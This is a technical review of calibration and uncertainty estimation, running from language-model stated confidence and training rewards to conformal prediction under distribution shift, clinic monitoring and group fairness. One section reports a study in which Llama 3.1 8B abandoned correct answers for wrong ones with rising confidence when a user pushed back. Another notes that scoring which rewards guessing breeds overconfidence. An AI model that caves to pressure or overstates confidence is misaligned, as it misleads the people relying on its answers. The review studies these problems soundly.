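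Tao and colleagues compared several methods on short factual questions. The table shows their results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For the first row, a small separate model converted hedging words such as "probably" into numbers.

| Method | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, PopQA | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words, after a request to hedge | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
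| Stated number | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| P(True) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Agreement in meaning among samples | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.22 |

*SimpleQA and PopQA are collections of factual questions. Higher AUROC and lower ECE are better.*

Agreement in meaning was the best calibrated on both collections, though an ECE of 0.22 is still poor. Perplexity separated right from wrong answers best on PopQA despite its high ECE, so a clinic with labelled answers could recalibrate it with Platt scaling or a similar method. Recalibration would do little for P(True), which barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Results for one model may not carry over to another. With gpt-5-mini on SimpleQA, hedging words did as well as stated numbers, at an AUROC of 0.81.

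### ConfidenceBench and newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 models in a benchmark published in July 2026. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, divided equally among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know. One question of the last kind asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times.

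The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The best models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The human baseline, a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

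Scoring worse than guessing is less damning than it sounds, because even a perfectly calibrated model can do so. For example, a model that is right on 69% of questions and always gives 69% as its confidence would score 0.214. A more informative comparison is with the score each model would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating that accuracy |
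|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

*The two best models, the volunteer and the five models that scored worse than 0.1875. The last column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).*

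By this standard, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant number, and two of the five models did better. The volunteer's confidence improved on the constant by 0.103, more than any model's did, although one person can't represent people in general. Flash-Lite was also among the newest models tested, so newer models aren't necessarily well calibrated.

Developers have since replaced the best models in this test, and they mostly report the newer models' errors rather than their calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, but the card's section on hallucinations doesn't report whether the model states lower confidence when it is wrong. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1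 comes closer to addressing calibration. On factual questions without outside sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, with about the same net accuracy score.

### How training distorts confidence

The scoring rule determines whether such a change counts as progress. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, an older model gets 450 right and 150 wrong, while a newer model gets 550 right and 250 wrong. The newer model scores 100 points higher if only right answers count, but both score 300 if each wrong answer cancels a right one.

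Hu and colleagues blame overconfidence partly on the first kind of scoring. When a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with any chance of success has a better expected score than an honest admission. If a wrong answer instead costs k points, answering pays only when

p − (1 − p) × k > 0, or p > k / (1 + k),

where p is the probability of being right. A penalty of 3 points makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. This is the referral threshold in another form, with a wrong answer as one error and needless silence as the other.

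Preference training can distort a model's probabilities in a different way. It adjusts the model towards answers that people rated highly, so the probability of a sentence reflects how much people liked such sentences as well as how likely they are to be true. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The models repeat this figure correctly when asked, but they simulate tosses using probabilities that don't match it. Token probabilities and repeated samples from such a model are therefore not necessarily more trustworthy than its stated confidence. Cacioli cites work by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence after preference training could be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it was still too high.

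### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also put confidence into the training reward. In a method called RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed, the model writes an answer and a confidence c, and receives

reward = z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer at full confidence costs 1. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

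p² − (c − p)².

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the model scores highest on average by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The first term grows with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, the average score is 0.36 for stating 60% and 0.20 for stating 100%.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this reward on Qwen3-8B, an open model. They trained the model on mathematics and evaluated it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, mostly factual questions.

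| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 59% | 0.34 | 45% | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.32 | 44% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 |
| Preparatory step, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 46% | 0.18 |

RLCR more than halved the calibration error on mathematics without losing accuracy. The improvement on other tasks was smaller, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 is still far too high for the confidence estimates to be reliable. Rewarding only right answers made calibration worse on the other tasks but slightly better on mathematics, so the evidence that such rewards always damage calibration is mixed.

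Wang and colleagues also found that the confidences stayed bunched at a few high values. Before this training, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only the replies it generates, so there were few chances to reinforce low confidences. In their analysis, the training signal for or against any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. After RLCR, accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematical benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

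To fix this, they first taught the model to use the whole confidence scale (the preparatory step in the table). They sampled 50 answers to each training question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 answers are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then trained the model on equal numbers of examples for each target. The model learned confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the correct ones.

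Cacioli found that low-confidence examples are important when training a model to state its confidence. The registered plan was to train Gemma to state the share of its ten samples that were correct, using only questions where its most common answer was right. That filter removed nearly all the low-confidence targets, and the AUROC of the stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A second attempt, which was not part of the registered plan, dropped the filter and raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model then stated almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and only 77% of the answers it gave 95% were right. Its accuracy on trivia also fell substantially, from 57% to 50%.

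### Where inflated confidence arises inside a model

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information missing from its stated confidence, but it can't show why that confidence is so high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in two small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion parameters each. Each model answered factual questions and stated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and asked for the confidence again. They focused on cases where confidence then fell sharply, which means the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the correct one.

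They compared the activations in the two versions and traced the inflated confidence to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Removing 3,000 of the roughly 528,000 connections between components in Qwen eliminated more than 70% of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones, and the result for Llama was similar. Many of the same components appeared for all three collections of questions, so the cause seems to lie in the model rather than in a particular topic.

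The team then shifted the activations of the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. On PopQA, this reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 and Llama's from 0.57 to 0.02. ECE also fell substantially in a check on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These ECE figures probably overstate the practical gain. Llama's ECE was lowest when the experimenters overwrote the activations completely, but its Brier score was then worse (0.161) than under a milder adjustment with a higher ECE (0.146). It is not yet known whether much larger models have a similar set of components.

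### Do hedging words track internal confidence?

Language models also express uncertainty in phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely that". These phrases could be informative even if a model used them differently from people, as long as it used each one consistently. Liu and Cohan tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence by the agreement among repeated replies, then averaged it over all the sentences containing each phrase. If "I think" appeared in three sentences with agreement of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, its average would be 0.7.

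Within one kind of task, the averages were fairly stable. Predicting a new sentence's internal confidence from the phrase it contained gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the averages came from a different task, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A doctor who had learned from experience what a model's "probably" meant for rashes could therefore be misled by the same word in an answer about drug doses.

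The phrases also had similar averages, so the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank the phrases consistently across tasks, in large part because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase of its own. When they left unhedged sentences out, the average correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. For several models, then, whether the model hedged was a better guide than which words it used.

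This test compares a model's wording with the consistency of its answers across samples, and doesn't measure whether those answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and never hedges would count as perfectly faithful.

### When the user pushes back

A doctor may well challenge a model's answer by asking, "Are you sure it isn't eczema?" Zhang and colleagues tested how such challenges affect a model's confidence. They asked Llama 3.1 8B factual questions from three collections, then sent a message designed to persuade it to change its answer. They calculated its confidence from token probabilities with the formula given earlier. The ECE rose by 0.20 on the first collection (from 0.06 to 0.26), 0.14 on the second and 0.10 on the third.

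The model switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In about 24% of the conversations where its confidence rose after the challenge, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Its stated confidence also became less well calibrated, with ECE on the first collection rising from 0.22 to 0.42. Gemma 2 9B was less affected, with an increase of about 0.05 for both measures on the same questions.

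Zhang and colleagues then trained a probe on multi-turn conversations to predict the share of correct answers among similar cases at the same turn. Its ECE for Llama after the challenge was between 0.02 and 0.06 on the three collections. This is a large improvement, but the method requires labelled conversations and access to the model's activations. A clinic without either can at least include follow-up questions when it tests a model, because good calibration on first replies may not last once the doctor starts to argue.

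## Keeping uncertainty estimates reliable when the data change

The calibration and coverage described so far hold only if new patients resemble those in the calibration data. A difference between the two groups is called a distribution shift, and it can make a well-tested model unreliable even when the model has not changed.

### Three kinds of change

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and diagnosis stays the same. Suppose the share of the invented clinic's patients who are over seventy rises from a fifth to half. The true frequency is 8% among these patients and 3% among the rest, so the overall frequency rises from 4% to 5.5%. The constant model from the first section still outputs 4% for everyone, so it is no longer calibrated. Few models predict every patient's risk correctly, but one that did would have stayed calibrated.

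Coverage can fail in the same way. Suppose the prediction sets omit the true diagnosis for 30% of patients over seventy and 5% of younger patients. The overall error rate is the 10% the clinic chose when a fifth of the patients are over seventy, but it rises to 17.5% when half are.

In label shift, a disease becomes more common but looks the same as before. If cancer rises from 4% to 8% of the clinic's patients, the odds of cancer for every photograph rise by a factor of about 2.09. A photograph that used to indicate a 3% risk now indicates a 6% risk, which is above the 5% referral threshold. Discrimination is unaffected, because the order of the risks is unchanged. Sets with a separate threshold for each diagnosis also keep their coverage, because each diagnosis looks the same as before, but ordinary sets may lose theirs. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions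 for Medical Image Classification*, tested ordinary sets on seven skin conditions and found that they covered harmless moles too often and all the other conditions, including melanoma, too rarely. Coverage would therefore fall if melanoma became more common.

A new camera can do more damage, because it may change how likely a given image is to show a melanoma. If it adds a reddish tint, a harmless mole might produce the image that a melanoma used to produce. Researchers call this concept shift. Even probabilities that used to be exactly right become wrong, and the model may also get worse at telling melanomas from harmless moles.

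### How far calibration falls

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard early test. It covered image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well for small changes, but its calibration error rose significantly with larger ones. Ensembles held up best, and five members gave most of the benefit. When networks trained on handwritten digits were given images from a completely different collection, most methods still gave high confidence.

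Hekler and colleagues found that three recent designs they tested, which were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, became better calibrated on a newly collected version of the dataset. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offset the underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes this benefit by correcting the underconfidence beforehand. For EVA, one of the three designs, it increased the ECE by 0.034 under the most severe distortions. The advantage also disappeared on skin lesions, where calibration error rose with distortion for every design tested. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet mainly to extensive training on similar images, which a clinic's model may not have had.

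Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two older network designs on one hospital system's chest X-rays and tested them on another's, for two conditions. The area under the ROC curve fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Temperatures fitted at the first hospital brought no clear benefit at the second. They barely changed the ECE, and the Brier score didn't improve for any of the four combinations of design and condition. All four temperatures were below 1, which raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong, so the average confidence of wrong answers rose in all four cases, for instance from 72% to 76%.

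A clinic can't assume that the calibration method that works best on familiar data will also work best on data from elsewhere. In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ranked calibration methods for models that link medical images with text, first on familiar data and then on data from elsewhere. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06.

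Coverage can fall far below its target when the population changes. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested kidney-disease models with a coverage target of 90% and found that coverage fell from 97% to between 22% and 25% on another population. Two of the models still gave nearly every patient a set with a single answer, so their output looked decisive but was wrong for about three patients in four.

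Some steps taken before the data change can help keep a model calibrated afterwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, compared methods on eight tasks with mostly realistic shifts, such as new scanners and new patient populations. Ensembles and models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten real cases, also helped. This probably makes the model more cautious in general, which would explain why calibration on familiar cases often got worse. For ensembles, the best approach was to apply temperature scaling to each member before averaging, without the texture pictures.

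### Detecting unfamiliar cases

The first step is to detect the change. To check a single photograph, the clinic can use the distance and disagreement measures from the section on estimating uncertainty. To check a whole month of photographs, it can train a classifier to distinguish them from the calibration photographs. If the classifier does better than chance, the data have changed.

Both checks work without diagnoses, but neither shows how much harm the change does. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using data from the COVID-19 period, applied two tests of the second kind. Both detected a change for every task, yet coverage afterwards ranged from 12% to 100%. A test of the photographs alone also cannot detect a change in their relation to the diagnosis if the photographs themselves look the same.

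### Recalibrating on recent cases

The clinic can refit its correction using recent diagnoses. For the label shift above, it only needs to change b, the constant that Platt scaling adds to every score gap. Raising b by 0.74, the natural logarithm of 2.09, turns 3% into 6% and corrects all the other risks too. If the risks are also too extreme or not extreme enough, the clinic has to refit the multiplier a as well. If the same features in a photograph now indicate a different diagnosis, it may have to retrain the model.

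Trying small changes such as recalibration before refitting the whole model seems sensible. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any updating was better than none, and that refitting never did better than recalibration and often needed substantially more data.

Even changing b requires outcomes from a fair number of patients. Among 200 recent patients, the clinic would expect 8 cancers at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and chance alone typically moves such counts by three or four. Prediction sets also need new labelled cases. Mehrtens and colleagues restored coverage on tissue images from new hospitals by recalibrating on 1,000 of those images, but each new site would need its own labelled set.

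### Weighting the calibration cases

Weighting can make prediction sets reliable again after a covariate shift without any new diagnoses. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced this method, which changes how the clinic calculates its threshold.

1. For each calibration case, estimate how many times as common such patients are now. This number is the case's weight.
2. Give the new patient a weight in the same way, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
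3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their weights, starting from the smallest score, until the total reaches 0.9. The score at that point is the threshold. The new patient's weight counts as if it belonged to an infinitely high score.

When the share of patients over seventy rises from 20% to 50%, each calibration case from that group gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 before rescaling, and each case from a younger patient gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The older patients' high scores now count for more, so the threshold rises and the prediction sets grow, which brings coverage back to 90%.

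Weighting the calibration cases reduces the effective sample size, which a common rule of thumb estimates as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For 100 calibration cases whose weights sum to 100 and whose squared weights sum to 156.25, the effective sample size is 100² / 156.25 = 64. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that coverage then varies more from one calibration set to another.

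The method also requires that the relation between photograph and diagnosis stay the same and that the weights be accurate. The clinic can calculate weights for age by counting patients, but for photographs it has to estimate them with a model. The calibration data must also include cases like the new ones. If every photograph from the new camera looks different from every old one, the clinic has no similar old photographs to give more weight to.

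For label shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis instead. If the cancer rate doubles from 4% to 8%, each cancer gets a weight of 2 and each benign lesion a weight of 0.92/0.96 ≈ 0.96. The clinic needs to know the new rate, perhaps from regional records.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the attempt to model the change. Their method checks whether each prediction set contained the truth and adjusts the next one:

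alpha_next = alpha_now + gamma × (alpha − miss).

Here alpha is the target miss rate, alpha_now is the working rate the clinic uses to find its threshold, and gamma is the step size. Miss is 1 if the last set omitted the true diagnosis and 0 if it didn't.

With alpha at 0.1 and gamma at 0.05, a miss moves the working rate from 0.100 to 0.100 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055, so the next set is larger. A hit moves it from 0.100 to 0.105, so the next set is slightly smaller. Nine hits undo one miss, so the rate settles only when about one set in ten misses. If the working rate falls below zero, the set includes every diagnosis and can't miss, so the rate climbs again.

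This gives a guarantee that holds however the data change. After T patients, the share of misses differs from alpha by at most

(0.9 + gamma) / (gamma × T).

With gamma at 0.05, this limit is 19/T, or 1.9 percentage points after 1,000 patients. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments to keep the sets stable, which gives a limit of 18 percentage points after the same number of patients. A larger gamma adapts faster but makes the sets jump between large and small.

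The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the whole stream of patients. A method that listed every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and none for the other would satisfy it. In the COVID-19 case study, the adaptive method restored average coverage under severe shift, but its sets became much less informative.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The update needs the true diagnosis before the next patient arrives, but a biopsy result may take weeks. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed a version of the update for late results. If results arrive 20 patients later, the result for patient 1 sets the working rate for patient 21, patient 2's result sets it for patient 22, and so on, as if 20 clinics each ran their own sequence. The limit above becomes 20 times as large, so the clinic needs 20,000 patients for the guarantee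 it would otherwise have after 1,000. The harm from this delay depends on how long conditions last. Results that are 20 patients old still help if a new camera stays in use for years, but they help much less if the mix of patients changes every few days.

A clinic that keeps a single working rate can instead adjust it too far, a problem that *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes as overshoot. If three misses come back together and the clinic takes a full step for each, the rate falls from 0.100 to −0.035, and every set then lists every diagnosis. Averaging results that arrive together into one step reduces the overshoot.

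The clinic gets biopsy results only for patients it refers, so it never learns the other patients' outcomes. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a 4% risk of cancer, and 4 of them have it. The doctor refers the 20 whose lesions seem most suspicious, and 3 of those prove to be cancers. The clinic sees a frequency of 15% and concludes that the model understates the risk, although it is perfectly calibrated. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) shows in simulations that this effect can bias estimates in either direction. Weighting can't correct the bias for kinds of lesions that doctors never refer, because the clinic has no outcomes for them.

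Random checks can solve the problem of missing feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the extreme case, in which the system never learns whether any set it issued contained the true answer. For a random share of cases, the system asks for the true answer instead of predicting, and it chooses its thresholds from those cases alone. The expected share is 10% for 1,000 cases and 1% for a million, and the possible shortfall in expected coverage shrinks at the same rate.

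*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests a similar audit, in which radiologists read a random sample of the images that the AI called normal. Such audits are slow when the disease is rare. If 2% of the patients below the clinic's referral threshold have cancer, a random 10% of 900 such patients will include about two cancers. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 4% rate would require auditing about 500 patients, which at 10% sampling means about 5,000 patients below the threshold.

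### When the AI's advice shapes the data

The model can also distort the data that the clinic later uses to correct it. Suppose again that the model gives 100 patients a 3% risk when their true risk is 8%. The doctor sends them all home without a biopsy, and the clinic records 100 benign lesions. Recalibrating on those records would push the 3% estimate towards zero. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop.

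In that example, the advice changes only what the clinic records, but when a model predicts the future, the advice can change the outcome. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Suppose it gives 100 patients a 30% risk, their doctors arrange early follow-up appointments, and only 15 return (invented figures). The model now appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital lowers the estimate to 15% to match, doctors may stop arranging the appointments, and 30 of the next 100 such patients would then return.

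The 30% figure was the risk without the model's help, but the new data show the risk with it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) discusses keeping a group of patients whose doctors don't see the model's output, which supplies up-to-date data on care without the model. If the model is useful, though, those patients lose its benefit. Causal inference methods can sometimes estimate the risk without the model's help even when there is no such group, but they depend on assumptions about why doctors acted as they did. At a minimum, the clinic should record what the model displayed and what the doctor then did, because without those records nobody can later separate the patients' original risk from the effect of the model's help.

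### A monitoring routine

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that hospitals often rely on informal complaints, occasional audits and incident reports, so they can miss a shift in the data for a long time. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that calibration drift was a consistent early sign of failure. It recommends regular calibration checks, even when only some outcomes are available.

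1. Before launch, test calibration and coverage on local patients. Save the usual range of photographs, stated risks and set sizes, and decide which changes will trigger a response.
2. Every week, check the signs that need no diagnoses, and log any new camera, software or referral guideline.
3. Every month, compare stated risks with the biopsy results that have arrived. Use patients above the referral threshold, because the doctor refers nearly all of them and their outcomes are almost complete.
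4. Throughout, have a specialist examine a small random share of the patients below the threshold.
5. When a sign crosses its limit, look for the cause before recalibrating.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Many photographs flagged as unfamiliar | New camera or lighting | Photograph the same lesions with both cameras and compare the outputs |
| Average stated risk jumps | New camera, or a different mix of patients | Compare patients' ages and referral routes with earlier months |
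| More cancers than the stated risks imply | Cancer has become more common, or the model now understates it | Check the random audit, then adjust b |
| Coverage well below target | Any of the three kinds of shift | Stop relying on the sets and collect new calibration cases |
| Doctors override the model more often | They have noticed errors, or their own habits have changed | Review the overridden cases |

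*Suggested responses for the invented clinic.*

The limits should allow for chance. If 100 patients above the threshold have an average stated risk of 22%, the clinic should expect 22 cancers, and chance alone would seldom produce more than 30. The clinic has no reason to recalibrate if it counts 25 cancers, but it does have reason to investigate if it counts 35. Until the clinic finds the cause of the excess, the doctor should treat the stated risks as unverified and give more weight to the examination.

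## Finding and correcting uncertainty estimates that are biased against groups

A system can meet its overall targets and still be much less reliable for one group of patients. Suppose the invented clinic's prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 92% of 900 patients but only 72% of the other 100. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 sets (828 + 72) contain the true diagnosis, which meets the clinic's 90% coverage target. But the sets miss the diagnosis for 28% of the smaller group, compared with 8% of the larger one.

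### Why estimates go wrong for some groups

The simplest cause is a shortage of training cases. If few of the training photographs show dark skin, the model mostly learns what lesions look like on light skin, and its confidence may be unjustified on dark skin. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a related failure in lending. An algorithm that aims to maximise profit may concentrate on likely customers and give everyone in a poorer community the same low probability of repaying. That probability can be right on average for the community but still harm the members who would have repaid.

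Noisier measurements are a second cause. For example, sun damage can make a lesion harder to see. A model trained mostly on clear photographs may rely on the obscured features as much as it would on clear ones, which makes its probabilities for sun-damaged skin too extreme. Recalibration can make these probabilities more moderate, but it can't restore the missing detail.

The hardest cause to find is bias in the labels. Suppose 6% of a group have cancer, but past specialists overlooked a third of those cancers, so the records show 4%. A model that outputs 4% for this group passes every calibration test against the records, and the doctor sends the patients home because 4% is below the referral threshold. Recalibrating on the same records would change a correct 6% to 4%. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) points out that if police are more likely to decide unfairly that members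 of minorities have violated parole, a model can reproduce that bias and still satisfy the usual fairness conditions. Only better labels can expose the problem, such as those from biopsies of a random sample of the group or from several years of follow-up.

### Auditing each group

The clinic audits the model on labelled cases that were not used to train or correct it. For each group, the clinic compares stated risks with observed frequencies, compares coverage with its target, and records the average prediction set size.

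Problems are difficult to detect in small groups. The table shows roughly how many patients *from the group* the clinic needs for an 80% chance of detecting a problem.

| Problem in the group | Testing one group | Testing twenty groups |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 72% instead of 90% | 30 | 50 |
| Coverage of 80% instead of 90% | 85 | 155 |
| Coverage of 85% instead of 90% | 315 | 580 |
| A true risk of 8%, stated as 4% | 235 | 420 |

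*Approximate numbers, with about a 5% chance of any false alarm.*

The numbers in the second column are higher because each test has to be stricter. Twenty ordinary tests would produce one false alarm on average. If the group makes up a tenth of the clinic's patients, finding 580 of its members requires collecting labels for about 5,800 patients.

An audit should also separate the size of a gap from the evidence for it. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses the running total of errors described in the section on calibration. It finds the range of predicted probabilities over which the total changes most, then divides that change by the standard deviation expected by chance. A gap of 0.05 might be 20 standard deviations in a large dataset but only 2 in a small one. A value of 2 is weak evidence, since a perfectly calibrated model averages about 1.6 on this measure. The group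 with the highest value determines the model's overall score.

Averages over broad groups can hide problems, just as the overall average can. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. They calibrated its prediction sets to have equal coverage for women and men, but within one occupation, coverage for women and men still differed by 16 percentage points.

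Comparing average set sizes can even reverse which group appears to have larger sets. Suppose women's sets at the clinic average 1.2 diagnoses for moles and 2.2 for other lesions, while men's average 1.1 and 2.0. Women have larger sets for both kinds of lesion, but if 90% of the women and 40% of the men come about moles, the women's overall average is 1.30 and the men's is 1.64. Gao and colleagues reweight the groups so that their mixes of cases are comparable. On the biographies, this reduced the number of such reversals from 20 to 2.

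### Correcting each group separately

The direct remedy for biased probabilities is to fit a separate correction for each group. For the constant model from the first section, this would replace 4% with 8% for patients over seventy and 3% for the rest. The doctor would then refer the 200 older patients, reducing the total expected loss by 120.

The matching remedy for prediction sets is group-wise, or Mondrian, conformal prediction. The clinic runs the split conformal procedure separately on each group's calibration cases, so each group has its own threshold and 90% guarantee. In the opening example, the threshold for the 100 badly served patients would rise and their sets would grow. The threshold for the other 900 would fall slightly, taking their coverage from 92% to about 90%.

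This also requires data from every group. Hullman and colleagues note that the typical deviation from target coverage shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration cases. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of a group's long-run coverage is about 1.7 percentage points with 300 cases from that group and about 5 points with 30. A group with 30 cases could therefore easily get 85% coverage despite a nominal 90% guarantee.

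Other variants change which groups or cases the guarantee protects. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) learns the groups from the data instead of fixing them in advance, because bias often affects only a few subgroups. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) adapts fairness conditions designed for single predictions to prediction sets. One such condition would require melanoma patients' sets to include "melanoma" equally often in every group, which matters more to the clinic than coverage averaged over mostly harmless moles.

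Gao and colleagues reduce gaps within finer groups without dividing the calibration data further. They adjust the scores by gender and occupation, then calibrate one threshold for each gender as before. On the biographies, the worst gap fell from 16.1 to 9.0 percentage points, and the average set grew by only 0.012 labels. Their rules limit what any such adjustment can achieve. No group that starts ahead may lose more than one point, and each gender's total coverage stays fixed, so raising women's coverage in one occupation lowers it in another.

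### Multicalibration

If each group has its own correction, it is unclear which one applies to a patient who belongs to two groups, such as someone over seventy who has worked outdoors for decades. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within every group on a list, including groups that overlap. Among the members of each group who receive a given probability, the outcome must occur at a rate within a chosen tolerance of that probability.

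Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration with an algorithm that searches for a group and a probability level where the predicted probability differs from the observed frequency by more than a set tolerance. It corrects the probability for those people, then searches again.

Suppose the clinic's list contains all patients, patients over seventy and outdoor workers. The model starts by giving everyone 4%.

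| Patients | Number | Cancers | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over seventy, outdoor | 100 | 10 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Over seventy, other | 100 | 6 | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Younger, outdoor | 200 | 12 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Younger, other | 600 | 12 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

*Invented figures. Each step corrects one group at one probability level.*

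Step 1 corrects the estimate for people over seventy to 8%, the share of them who have cancer. Step 2 corrects the estimate for outdoor workers at 8%, because 10% of them have cancer. Only 6% of the over-seventies who remain at 8% have cancer, so step 4 corrects their estimate too. Younger outdoor workers benefit most from correcting for both age and outdoor work. Correcting for age alone would have given them an estimate of 3% and sent them home, although their true risk of 6% is above the threshold.

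Every correction lowers the average squared error of the predictions. Correcting a share *w* of the patients by a gap *g* lowers it by *w* × *g*², which is 0.2 × 0.04² = 0.00032 for step 1. The error can't fall below zero, so the loop must end after a limited number of corrections, as long as it ignores very small groups and gaps within the tolerance. Practical versions often make smaller corrections. The one in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) moves the probabilities by only a fifth of the tolerance each time.

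With real data, the algorithm can start correcting for chance variation. Each correction changes which patients share a probability level, so the algorithm uses the same data to choose the next test and to run it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this problem by adding random noise to the observed frequencies, a technique from privacy research. The number of cases their guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Hullman and colleagues consider these data requirements impractical with even a moderate number of possible labels.

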